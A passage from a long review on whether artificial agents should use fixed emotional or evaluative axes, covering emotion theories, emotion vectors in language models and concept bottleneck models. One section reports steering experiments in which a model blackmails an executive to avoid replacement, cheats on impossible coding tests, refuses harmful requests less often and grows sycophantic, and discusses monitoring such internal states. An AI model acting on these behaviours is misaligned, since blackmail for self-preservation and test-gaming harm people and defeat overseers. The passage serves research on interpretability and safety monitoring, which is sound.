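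The evidence is weaker for the population hypothesis's distinctive claim that bodily responses vary because situations demand different actions. Siegel and colleagues could not test this directly, because few of the studies had measured those demands. They found that differences in method, such as whether researchers used films or imagery, explained very little of the variation. This makes it harder to dismiss the variation as an accident of method, but it does not identify the cause.

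Research on faces has a similar history. In 1971, Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen reported that people with no exposure to Western culture could match facial expressions to six emotions. Bonard and Cortal describe this as evidence for basic emotions, innate programs that evolution shaped for recurring problems. But people who match a face to an emotion may not make that face when they feel the emotion. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett and colleagues, including EMA's co-creator Stacy Marsella, concluded that people do scowl in anger and smile in happiness more often than chance would predict, but that expressions vary substantially across cultures, situations and individuals. They also found that a scowl often communicates something other than anger, so an agent that read every scowl as anger would make many mistakes.

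Researchers have also failed to find a separate brain region for each emotion. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* notes that the amygdala is involved in fear and the insula in disgust, but that neither region is necessary or sufficient for experiencing the emotion. The study looks for patterns spread across several brain networks that serve attention, memory and other general functions. Such patterns might still distinguish fear from anger, so an emotion could have a neural signature without having its own region.

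All this evidence concerns emotion categories. Siegel and colleagues left valence and arousal to a separate analysis, and they did not test whether the body responds differently when people think an event is controllable. Their results are a concern for a designer who wants an axis called "anger", but they have little bearing on an axis called "control".

### Whether two dimensions are enough

Even if valence and arousal are all that remains fixed, an agent may need more than those two. Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner (2017) collected people's reports of how 2,185 short videos made them feel and found 27 distinct varieties of experience, connected by gradual transitions. Labels such as "amusement" captured the reports better than ratings of valence and arousal did. Scherer adds that Cowen and Keltner later found that valence and arousal do not correlate strongly across cultures, which casts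 some doubt on the claim that these two are the universal foundation.

Scherer also cites research by Johnny Fontaine and colleagues on the meanings of emotion words in many languages. They needed four dimensions to describe these meanings: valence, arousal, novelty and power (how far a person feels able to cope). In several of their studies, power accounted for more of the differences between words than arousal did. Power is close to the appraisal of control, so an agent with only valence and arousal would lack a dimension that appraisal theorists had already proposed.

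Russell could reply that core affect is a raw feeling that comes before concepts, whereas these studies asked people for words or for reports that used them. On this view, people with many emotion concepts will naturally report many kinds of experience. Scherer answers that Russell's two dimensions came largely from studies of words and faces, and that no study has shown that the raw feeling has exactly two dimensions.

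The dispute over core affect may be hard to resolve, but valence and arousal clearly discard distinctions that people readily make. An agent does not necessarily need 27 axes to represent the 27 emotion categories, since five yes-or-no questions can separate 32 cases. The categories also come from people who were watching videos and had no decisions to make, so they may not match the distinctions an agent needs to act. A household robot, for example, needs to know whether it can do anything about a storm, but it might never need to tell awe from nostalgia.

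### How far the theories have converged

Scherer thinks the rival camps exaggerate their differences. He argues that all the major theories now accept the same outline, in which an emotion is an episode that begins when something important happens to a person. Evaluation, bodily change and readiness to act influence one another as the episode unfolds. The person feels some of this and may then name it. In his view, the camps have mostly studied different parts of this process, with basic emotion theorists concentrating on expression, appraisal theorists on evaluation, and constructionists on feeling and naming.

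This view has considerable support. Russell's framework includes appraisals, and Scherer has long held that there are as many emotional experiences as there are combinations of appraisal results, with words like "anger" covering the common ones. This is hard to distinguish from Russell's view that people use such words for cases close to a prototype. Others outside the appraisal camp have also called for an end to the dispute. *Beyond Right and Wrong Fostering Connection in Emotion Theory Debates* (2025) argues that theories of basic and constructed emotion complement each other because they address different questions.

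But Scherer's outline does not settle the main disagreement between Barrett and the causal appraisal theorists, which is whether appraisal produces anger or is part of the description of it. He concedes that most other theorists do not share the idea that applying a concept creates the emotion, and he expects further debate about the direction of the arrows in his diagram. That direction matters because a causal theory consists mostly of claims about what causes what. The camps agree more about which components an emotion has than about how those components work.

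A designer can use that partial agreement. Theorists on both sides expect an angry person to see the event as bad and someone else as responsible, so a list of such distinctions does not depend on which side is right about causation.

### The argument from appraisal theory to fixed axes

Engineers already take axes from emotion theories. Bonard and Cortal describe how researchers who train programs to detect emotion in text have borrowed from all three kinds of theory. Some label each sentence with a category such as happiness. Others rate it for pleasantness and arousal, so "His voice soothes me" might score 4 out of 5 for pleasantness and 1 out of 5 for arousal. A third group rates the event the sentence describes on appraisals such as suddenness and control. As a result, it is often impossible to compare the three groups' findings.

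In that field, the choice of theory matters directly, because the programs are supposed to detect human emotion. An agent's evaluative state has a different job, which is to help the agent act well. The case for borrowing appraisals therefore needs an argument, and the usual one runs as follows:

1. Human evaluation uses a fixed set of dimensions.
2. Human evaluation works well.
3. So artificial agents should use the same dimensions.

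The first premise goes beyond the evidence. People can describe emotional events on a common set of scales, but this does not show that their brains compute a value on each one. Suppose a designer trains the household robot without any named axes, and observers then rate a hundred events for relevance and control. The ratings might predict the robot's behaviour very well, because it acts when an event is relevant and controllable and otherwise carries on. Yet the robot may contain no variable for either, so a description that fits a system closely does not necessarily show how to build it.

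The second premise leaves open what human evaluation works well for. It helped people's ancestors survive and raise children, in vulnerable bodies and among others who might cheat them. Resentment of unfair treatment may have helped them by discouraging others from repeating it, but a household robot that resented its owner would be worse at its job. Human evaluation also fails by its own standards, as when someone squashes a spider out of fear despite knowing it is harmless. Where it succeeds, the dimensions may not be the reason, since people also learn from rewards, plan ahead and ask for advice.

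Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would require a third, that no other set of axes would serve the agent better. Evolution could only modify existing nervous systems, whereas a designer can give an agent thousands of learned variables or an exact record of every past decision. Nothing in the psychology of emotion shows that such an agent would evaluate its situation badly.

The narrower argument from Skerry and Saxe's results is that people can more easily follow an agent that reports its state in familiar terms such as blame and control. This argument avoids most of the problems above because it doesn't depend on how human brains produce emotions, and it would hold even if Barrett were right about all of them. But it requires evidence that the reports help people and match what drives the agent's behavior. Experiments with users and measurements on agents can provide that evidence,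 while further studies of human anger can't.

### The argument from constructionism to learned representations

Constructionism can be used to argue the opposite, that an agent with axes that a designer fixed in advance will fail because human evaluative categories are learned and depend on context. This argument has at least as many gaps as the one it opposes, though it appeals to anyone who already agrees with Sutton that hand-built knowledge holds systems back.

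The constructionist evidence against fixed categories concerns emotions such as anger and fear, whereas most proposed value axes are not emotions, so it does not bear directly on them. "How likely is this to injure someone?" has an answer on a scale, and nobody has shown that likelihood of injury is really a set of unrelated cases, as fear might be. Constructionists also describe every feeling by valence and arousal, so their own theory includes two fixed axes.

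The argument also assumes that a machine cannot have what human brains lack. But an artificial system, unlike a brain, has a designer who can decide what "danger" means and hold that definition constant. A smoke alarm is useful because it responds to smoke in the same way in every country. Even if no human brain contains a fixed variable for safety, an engineer can still build one, and the question is then whether it improves the agent.

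An agent can also respond differently to different situations while using a fixed axis. An open window might lower the household robot's safety score at night, when the house is empty, but have no effect on a hot afternoon while the owner is reading beside it. The axis is the same in both cases, and the scorer takes the context into account. With a low score, the robot can still choose whether to close the window, wake the owner or call for help. Siegel and colleagues found that bodily responses vary within an emotion, and constructionists explain this by the different actions that situations require. An agent's scorers and planning can provide the same flexibility without changing its named axes.

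Finally, human brains never had to be readable to an engineer. In Russell's account of core affect, people feel good or bad without access to the causes, so they may blame the train for a mood that began with a poor night's sleep. A robot that faithfully copied core affect would have the same defect and would have to guess why its valence had fallen. A program can instead record which event changed which score and by how much. An agent built that way would resemble a human less closely but would be easier for its owner to correct.

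With these gaps filled, the argument becomes a prediction that for some tasks, no list of axes a designer can write down will contain everything an artificial agent needs. That may well be true, and constructionism makes it more plausible because it suggests that people developed their evaluative vocabulary for local purposes, not as a complete account of what matters. But the way to test the prediction is to build agents with named axes and measure what they miss.

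### What a designer can take from the dispute

The most useful lesson from constructionism is that one name can cover very different states. In Russell's example, a woman called Alice might freeze when afraid of falling, speed towards the airport when afraid of missing a flight, buy bonds when afraid for her shares, and phone the doctor when afraid that her child is ill. She might also pay to be frightened by a film. Russell asks what these cases share, apart from the word "fear", that they do not share with everything else.

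If a household robot's score on a safety axis drops from 0.8 to 0.3, the cause might be an unlocked window, a pan left on the stove or an owner who has fallen on the stairs. Each requires a different response, but the score alone doesn't show which one occurred. The designer can divide the axis into intrusion, fire and injury, or store a record of what the score is about alongside it. Russell's distinction between a free-floating feeling and one with an object supports the second option.

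A shared name can also hide errors. Suppose the scorer judges 95% of situations involving windows correctly but only 60% of those involving stoves. If the test set contains nine window cases for every stove case, the overall accuracy is 91.5%, which looks reassuring despite the frequent errors on stoves. Similarly, heart rate rises on average in anger, but that average is a poor guide to any particular angry person. A designer should therefore test a named axis separately in each kind of situation it is supposed to cover.

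Culture matters most when the scorer learns from examples people have labelled. A scorer for "respect" that learned from one group's labels will reproduce that group's concept. It may treat silence at dinner as rude in a household where silence is polite. Keeping the name fixed does not prevent this and could even hide it, because two households may each believe they have asked for the same thing.

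Neither theory settles how a machine will organise its evaluations if nobody specifies them. Constructionists think people learn their emotion concepts largely from the language and behaviour of those around them. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and have no bodily signals to interpret, so they offer an unusual chance to see which evaluative distinctions a system picks up from language alone.

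## The emotional axes that language models learn without being given them

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, in a large collection of text. Nobody programs it to represent emotions, but a model that can distinguish a frightened character from a bored one will better predict what that character says next. If the variables it forms for this purpose match human words, a designer could let training produce the axes of an evaluative state and name them afterwards. Bobu and colleagues doubted that human names would fit a robot's learned variables by chance. Human names are more likely to fit a language model's variables, because the model learns from people's descriptions of what they feel and want.

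### A direction for each emotion

As a language model reads, each of its layers represents every token (a word or fragment of one) as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and look for directions in that space that correspond to concepts. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They worked in four steps:

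1. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "blissful", "desperate" and "sullen".
2. They had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each word, 12 on each of 100 topics. A character felt the emotion, but the story could not use the word or its direct synonyms.
3. They ran the stories through the model, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions.
4. They removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text, since these probably had nothing to do with emotion.

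This produced one emotion vector per word. The vector for "afraid" is roughly the difference between the model's activations on stories about fear and its activations on emotional stories in general. Projecting the model's current activations onto the vector gives a number for how active "afraid" is at that moment.

The vectors respond to situations as well as to emotional words. In one test, a cheerful user reported taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and asked for help getting more. The messages differed by one digit, but the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous dose in the model's later layers.

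### Two familiar axes and a large remainder

Sofroniew and colleagues then used principal component analysis to see how the 171 vectors were arranged. This method finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and separated serene, reflective states from angry or playful ones.

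For the 45 words that people had rated in an earlier study, the researchers compared these positions with the ratings. The first component correlated at 0.81 with valence and the second at 0.66 with arousal. Valence and arousal are the two dimensions of Russell's core affect, and nobody had instructed the model to use them.

However, the two components together account for only 41% of the variance. Some of the other 59% presumably distinguishes emotions that are equally unpleasant and equally intense, and some may reflect incidental features of the stories. The components also differ from the human axes. Valence ratings account for about 66% of the variation along the first component (a correlation of 0.81), and arousal ratings account for about 44% of the variation along the second. Variance is a poor guide to importance, since a distinction that accounts for little of it could still have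 a large effect on what the model does.

The percentages also depend on the word list. The researchers chose the list, and the model contributed only the arrangement of the emotions without prompting. If the researchers had included 50 more words for kinds of anger, differences within anger would have taken up a larger share. Because the search began with English emotion words, it could not find an evaluative variable that has no name.

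Sofroniew and colleagues do not find the arrangement surprising, and expect that a much simpler model of word meaning would show something similar. In *The Shape of Stories Inside Neural Networks*, the interpretability company Goodfire reports a comparable two-dimensional space in the ratings that language models gave to stories, and attributes it to the emotional humans who wrote the training text. The geometry is therefore good evidence that human writing is organised partly by valence and arousal, but much weaker evidence that an agent needs those axes to evaluate its own situation.

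It does not settle the dispute between psychologists either. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object that a consistent vector for each emotion fits badly with evidence that the same emotion produces varied patterns in human brains. They think the vectors represent the meanings of emotion words, not emotional states. They may be right, but the method guarantees some of the consistency, because averaging the model's activations over 1,200 stories yields a single vector for fear however much those activations vary between stories.

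### Changing the activations

A correlation cannot show that a model uses a vector, but researchers can test this by steering. They add the vector to the model's activations while it runs, or subtract it, and observe what changes.

Sofroniew and colleagues first measured the model's preferences among 64 activities by asking it to choose between the two activities in every pair, in both orders. They converted the 4,032 choices into Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players by wins and losses. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The "blissful" vector tended to be more active on activities with high scores (a correlation of 0.71), and the "hostile" vector on activities with low scores (−0.74).

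They then steered the model while it read half of the activities, but not the other half. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, an activity previously tied with another would win about 77% of their comparisons after the first change and about 15% after the second. Across 35 vectors, the more strongly a vector had correlated with preference, the more it shifted preference when added (r = 0.85).

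So the vectors influence the model's choices. But the researchers added them to the words that described each activity, which may have changed how the model interpreted the activity. If "write a poem" comes to mean something like "write a hostile poem", the model may evaluate it differently even though its criteria haven't changed.

The effects on misconduct were larger. In one test, the model played a company's email assistant. It learned that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The table shows how often the model blackmailed the executive when the researchers steered with a strength of 0.05, or 5% of the typical size of the activations.

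| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 for this test because the final version so often recognised the scenario as a test that it blackmailed no one. They found a similar pattern in seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5% of the time under the strongest steering away from "desperate" and about 70% under the strongest steering towards it. In one transcript, a model steered towards desperation cheated without any sign of emotion in its text.

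Valence alone does not explain these results. Sofroniew and colleagues note that steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both reduced blackmail. Adding arousal does not seem to be enough either. "Desperate" and "nervous" both describe unpleasant, activated states, yet blackmail fell when the researchers suppressed desperation and rose when they suppressed nervousness. With nervousness suppressed, the model sounded confident and expressed few moral reservations. A monitor that tracked only valence and arousal could therefore miss a difference that matters for safety.

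Steering the model's positive emotions involved a trade-off. Moving it towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users when it should not, and moving it away from them made it harsher.

### Whose emotion the vectors track

Anyone who wants to read an agent's evaluative state needs to know that the reading is about the agent. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model has one set of emotion vectors for whoever is speaking and a nearly perpendicular set for the other party. The model uses both sets for users, fictional characters and the Assistant, the character that Claude plays in conversation, and they found no set reserved for the Assistant.

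The readings are also short-lived. They reflect the emotion relevant to the text the model is processing or about to produce, and need not stay constant over a conversation. Readings taken just before a reply begins predict its emotional tone well (r = 0.87).

Suppose a household robot runs on such a model and its owner says, "I'm terrified that someone will break in." A high reading for "terrified" may describe the owner. If the conversation turns to dinner, the reading may drop even though the front door is still open. A reinforcement learner's value function would stay low because it depends on the state of the house, not the topic of conversation.

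To look for a lasting state, the researchers trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions a character had, even when the character hid it or discussed something else. On new examples of the same kind, it was right 76% of the time for hidden emotions and 39% for characters discussing a neutral topic, compared with about 7% for guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of its training examples.

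A lasting state could still exist in a form these methods miss. Attention lets language models use earlier text, so the model may reconstruct the Assistant's emotional situation when needed instead of keeping it active. That may work well for the model, but a designer would have no single persistent value to read.

### The same axes in other models

Other groups have found similar axes in open-weight models. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with nine stories per emotion. The first component correlated with valence at up to 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, close to the figure for Claude. The second component tracked arousal less reliably, with correlations of up to 0.45 and 0.41 when Gemma wrote the stories but no more than 0.21 in either model when Apertus wrote them.

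The location of the valence axis also differed between models. In Gemma it was clearest at layer 16 of 42 and then faded, while in Apertus it appeared only in the second half of the network. Even within one model, the direction that best matched valence changed from layer to layer, so an engineer can't assume that an axis found in one layer or model will work in another.

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) report in *Emotions Where Art Thou* that a small set of emotional dimensions carries over to eight datasets in five languages. The axes are therefore less likely to be peculiar to English stories, although emotional writing in different languages has much in common.

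Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, took a more direct route to the two axes. They computed vectors for 27 emotions from Reddit-style labelled comments in an existing dataset, then asked the model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal. A regression found the combination of principal components that best reproduced the valence ratings:

valence axis = (b₁ × component 1) + (b₂ × component 2) + …

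A second regression did the same for arousal. In the model Llama 3.1-8B, the resulting axes correlated with the ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. But a regression that combines several components can fit 27 points very closely, so it is fairer to test the axes on new material. When the researchers projected 44,728 English words onto them, the correlations with human ratings were at best 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, which means the arousal axis accounted for only about 5% of the variation in people's ratings of single words. Sun, Yan and colleagues point out that arousal depends on context, which single words lack.

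Steering along the arousal axis nevertheless had strong effects. Llama refused 86.5% of a set of harmful requests without steering, 59.5% when the researchers raised arousal, and 93.5% when they lowered it by the same amount. Larger changes brought refusals down to 5%, but at that strength 29% to 71% of arousal-steered outputs were no longer normal text. Raising arousal also made the model agree more often with users' stated political opinions.

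Steering may work more through vocabulary than through evaluation, by making certain opening words more likely. Sun, Yan and colleagues observe that refusals tend to begin with words such as "I can't", and compliant answers with words such as "Here" or "Yes". The refusal words lie towards low valence and low arousal in the model's internal space. When the researchers froze the model's scores for 21 of these opening tokens, refusals fell from 86.5% to 26%, while freezing random tokens changed nothing.

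Steering towards low arousal still raised refusals from 26% to 44% with the tokens frozen. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these words matter for refusal than that steering works mainly through them. Either way, a change in behaviour does not prove that researchers have changed the model's judgement of what is good or bad.

The effects may not transfer between models either. Lowering arousal reduced sycophancy in Llama, whereas steering towards "calm" increased it in Claude. These results do not strictly contradict each other, because calm is pleasant as well as low in arousal and the two groups used different tests. But they show that an axis's name is a poor guide to the effects of steering along it.

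### Appraisals inside language models

Valence and arousal capture little about why a situation is bad. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak and colleagues (2025) looked in models' activations for the distinctions that appraisal theorists consider important. They gave the models descriptions of situations and applied probes to the activations as the models worked out what the person would feel. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that tries to predict a human label from the activations. If it can predict, for instance, whether a person caused an event, the activations contain that information.

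Tak and colleagues conclude that the models infer emotions through internal structures resembling appraisals. This is encouraging for a designer who wants more than two axes, because blame and control call for different remedies. But the probes tested for concepts that psychologists had already named, and the models were judging other people's situations. A model might accurately represent whether a woman who missed her train could still get to her interview, but have no comparable variable for whether it can finish its own task.

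### Steering an agent along chosen dimensions

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, built E-STEER, a system that can move a model along valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control). To find these dimensions, they ran the same task with different emotional labels and passed the model's activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then compared the features across labels. For each dimension, they took the 50 features that changed most and kept those that changed consistently.

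They applied this to Qwen3-8B, both alone and inside an agent that plans a task, decides whether to revise the plan and carries it out. They report that emotional settings affected reasoning, safety and the agent's decisions, and that the effects built up over successive steps. Many of the relationships were nonlinear, so increasing a dimension could help up to a point and then do harm. A weighted sum assumes that each extra unit on an axis adds the same amount, so it would describe these effects poorly.

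Sun, Li and colleagues measure the benefit of emotion partly by comparing the best setting with a neutral one. The best of many settings will usually look better than neutral even if the differences are random, so the size of the gain needs checking on fresh tasks. The three dimensions came from psychology, not from the model, so the study combines the two approaches to design. People choose and name the axes, then look for learned features to use as their scorers.

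### From emotion concepts to an agent's own evaluation

In *Do bots feel bad?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2026) examines whether any of these internal states work like valence in humans and animals, leaving aside whether the models feel anything. Williams accepts that researchers have found states that distinguish good from bad, vary in strength and respond systematically to situations. But a belief that someone else is unhappy could meet the same conditions.

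Williams therefore also asks that a valenced state motivate an agent to seek more of what is pleasant and less of what is unpleasant. The state may also serve as a common currency for comparing very different options, and it should be the agent's own. The emotion-vector study offers little evidence on the first two points. It offers some evidence against the third, because the model uses the same vectors for everyone. Williams also notes that Sofroniew and colleagues steered with individual emotions and never along the valence component.

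Two other studies come closer to measuring how an agent evaluates its own situation. In *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Ren and colleagues gave models a command that ended the conversation. Models tended to use it more in the kinds of conversation they rated as making them less happy, though the link was much stronger in some models than in others. Williams suggests a simpler explanation for part of this link. A model may have learned which topics are inappropriate, and this could lead it both to rate those conversations lower and to end them.

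The other study, *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026), by Han and colleagues, examines the closest match to a reinforcement learner's evaluative state. They trained a small model to move through a text maze in which one emoji brought a reward and another a penalty. They chose emoji with no obvious emotional meaning. They then extracted one vector for moves that led to the reward and another for moves that led to the penalty. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, so together they formed something like a single axis.

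Outside the maze, this axis also tracked whether the model had answered mathematics questions correctly. Steering towards the penalty end made the model less confident, more likely to refuse requests and prone to loops of self-doubt. Steering had the same effects in a copy that had never been exposed to the maze, which suggests that training used an existing axis. Han and colleagues describe the axis as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals.

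The axis is somewhat related to emotional valence, since the reward vector falls on the pleasant side of the emotion vectors' first component and the penalty vector on the unpleasant side. But the cosine similarity between the axis and that component is only 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. Two random directions in so large a space would usually be even closer to perpendicular, so the overlap is probably real. It is still small, so a designer who measured the valence of emotion words would mostly be measuring something other than progress towards the model's goals.

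Williams adds that Han and colleagues measured the axis after a move or an answer, not while the model was choosing. The best evidence for a value that guides choices comes from Gilg and colleagues, whom Williams also discusses. They found a direction that tracked how much a model preferred each task, and steering along it could make the model choose a task it would normally reject. But removing the direction left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged, so the direction can be only part of the mechanism. The steering effect appeared in Gemma-3-27B but not in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B.

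### Reading learned states after training

Sofroniew and colleagues propose monitoring emotion vectors in deployed models, so that a surge in the desperation vector would trigger a closer check of the model's output. They warn against simply training models not to express negative emotions, because a model might learn to suppress the expression while the internal state continued to affect its behaviour.

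This kind of monitor does not require a full understanding of the model, which some researchers no longer aim for. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains why a team at Google DeepMind turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to methods it could test on practical safety problems. One reason was that simple steering had worked better than more complex methods in Anthropic's research on whether models know they are being tested.

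Steering is one way to check a reading, whatever method produced it. If a monitor indicates that a household robot is worried about an open window, suppressing the activity behind that reading should make the robot less likely to close the window. If the robot closes it just as often, the reading may describe something the robot represents but does not act on.

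## Concept bottleneck models and what they cost in accuracy

A designer can build readable variables into a network instead of searching for them after training. A concept bottleneck model does this by predicting a set of named concepts and computing its output only from those predictions, so anyone can read the values the output depends on. The output may be less accurate, because the model has to ignore everything the concepts leave out. Most measurements of this loss come from image classification, where researchers can compare the error rates of networks with and without the bottleneck.

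### How the bottleneck works

The idea is older than its name, but Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned it into a general method. One of their tasks was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays. The model has two parts:

1. The encoder g takes the input x (the x-ray) and predicts a value for each named concept, such as bone spurs or narrowing of the joint.
2. The predictor f takes those values and predicts the output (the severity of the arthritis).

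The whole model computes f(g(x)). Since f receives only the concept values g(x), two x-rays with the same concept values get the same grade, however different they look. In an agent's evaluative state, g would be the set of scorers and f the rule that combines their scores, such as a weighted sum.

Most networks need little change to work this way. The designer resizes one layer so that it has one unit per concept, then adds a training penalty for units that differ from people's concept labels. The training examples need labels for both the concepts and the output, but the finished model needs only the input. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training it:

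- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts, and f learns to predict the output from people's concept labels. The designer connects them only after training.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, then f learns from g's predictions, so f can adjust to g's usual mistakes.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together, and training minimises a combined loss over all the examples:

loss = output error + λ × (sum of the concept errors)

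The weight λ (lambda) sets how much errors in predicting the concepts count during training. At zero, the concept labels have no effect and the model is an ordinary network. As λ grows very large, the result approaches sequential training. At values in between, training can change what a concept unit responds to if that improves the output. For example, a unit named "bone spurs" might start to respond to some other sign of severe arthritis.

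### Correcting a concept

The bottleneck also lets a person correct the model while it is in use. Suppose a simplified model grades knees from 0 to 3 with this rule:

severity = 0.6 × narrowing + 0.4 × bone spurs

For one patient, g predicts 1 for narrowing and 3 for bone spurs, so the grade is 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8. The radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets that concept to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.6 without retraining. This correction, called an intervention, changes a value inside the model. It doesn't predict what would happen if a surgeon removed a real spur.

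Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the radiologists' values. On the knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. The independent model improved the most when all ten were corrected, because its predictor had learned from true concept values. But in a joint model with λ at only 0.01, replacing predicted concepts with true ones slightly increased the error, because the model's concept values no longer meant quite what their names suggested.

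People have limited time for corrections, so it matters which concepts the model asks about. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, score each possible question as follows:

score = α × (uncertainty about the concept) + β × (expected effect on the output) − γ × (cost of asking)

The weights α, β and γ are tuned on separate data. With five questions per case, this method improved accuracy by 5–10% over competing methods on images of birds, knees and chests. A household robot could use the same rule to decide when to disturb its owner. It would ask whether a visitor is a friend only if it was unsure and the answer might change what it did.

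### The first measurements

Koh and colleagues tested the models on 36,369 knee x-rays with 10 concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the wings are black. The table gives the error on new images. For knees, the error is the root mean square error in grades, a measure of typical error that gives large mistakes more weight. For birds, it is the share of photographs where the model named the wrong species.

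| Model | Knees | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck slightly improved accuracy. On the bird photographs, the independent model made 6.5 more mistakes per 100 than the ordinary network. Joint training reduced this gap to 2.4, but it is also the method that allows the learned concepts to stop matching their names.

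The bottleneck models had an advantage because they learned from concept labels that the ordinary network never received. Koh and colleagues therefore also trained a network to predict the concepts as a side task, without forcing its output to depend on them. Its error on knees was 0.425, close to that of the best bottleneck models, so much of their benefit there may come from the extra labels rather than the bottleneck. On birds, its error was 16.2%, lower than that of any bottleneck model and 3.7 points below the joint model's.

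Koh and colleagues also tested whether concepts could be recovered after training instead of being specified beforehand, by training linear probes on a finished ordinary network. The probes got 9.3% of the bird concepts wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. On knees, the typical concept error was 0.68 for the probes and about 0.53 for the bottlenecks. Learning only to name species doesn't require a network to keep every attribute in an easily readable form, so a designer who already knows which concepts matter does better to train for them. The result may not carry over to large language models, which learn from far more varied material.

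### Concept labels that identify the species

The bird result looks better than it should because of how Koh and colleagues prepared the concept labels. People had described each photograph separately, and their descriptions were inconsistent, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every photograph of a crow received the label "black wings", even if the photograph didn't show the wings.

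Each species then has its own fixed combination of 112 answers, so a model that predicted them all correctly could simply look up the species. Descriptions of individual photos are less informative, because a bird may have its back to the camera, and males and females of one species can look different.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters on CUB, the bird dataset. The species-wide labels agreed with the original descriptions in only about 82% of cases. Given only the original descriptions, without the photographs, the best of several kinds of classifier named the right species 37.5% of the time. That is far below the 70% or more that concept models usually achieve on these birds, though it isn't a strict ceiling, since only one person described each photograph and people make mistakes.

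They also trained a joint bottleneck with each kind of label. It reached 72.6% accuracy with species-wide labels and 58.2% with the original descriptions. An ordinary network doesn't use concept labels, so its accuracy would be the same in both cases, and the bottleneck falls 14 points further behind it with the original descriptions. Still, 58.2% is well above 37.5%, which suggests that the concept scores carry information beyond what people recorded.

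The knee result doesn't have this flaw, because radiologists labelled each x-ray individually. Designers of evaluative axes should do the same with their own examples. Giving every photograph of a kitchen the same safety label would be as misleading as labelling a crow "black wings" when its wings are hidden, because some of the photographs might show a kitchen on fire.

### Wider bottlenecks and automatic concepts

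Later researchers tried to remove the accuracy cost, the expense of labelling, or both. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) give each concept a list of numbers in place of a single one. For every concept, the network produces one list for the case where the concept is present and another for the case where it is absent. It also estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and mixes the lists accordingly:

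concept's list = p × (list if present) + (1 − p) × (list if absent)

To intervene, a person sets p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two lists. On the bird task, each list has 16 numbers, so the predictor receives 1,792 numbers while the reader sees 112 probabilities. The model can be more accurate because the predictor receives more information, but the probabilities no longer show everything the output depends on.

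In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) replaced the human labellers with two models. They asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class, then filtered out concepts that were too long, too similar to each other or too close to the class name. They used CLIP, which measures how well a text matches an image, to produce the concept scores for training. They also limited the final layer to about 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class so that a person could read the reasons for a decision.

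Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to text in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. They had ChatGPT propose concepts for each class, scored each text by its similarity to each concept, and trained a layer of a language model to reproduce the scores. A final linear layer chose the class. They report that a version for generating text also matches the performance of standard models.

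Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to narrow the accuracy gap by training the bottleneck's final layer to match an unrestricted classifier's outputs as well as the correct answers. They also varied the encoder, the network that turns an image into features before any concepts are used.

The table compares each method's accuracy with that of an unrestricted model in the same study. ImageNet is a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, and ImageNet100 uses 100 of those kinds.

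| Study and task | With concepts | Unrestricted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
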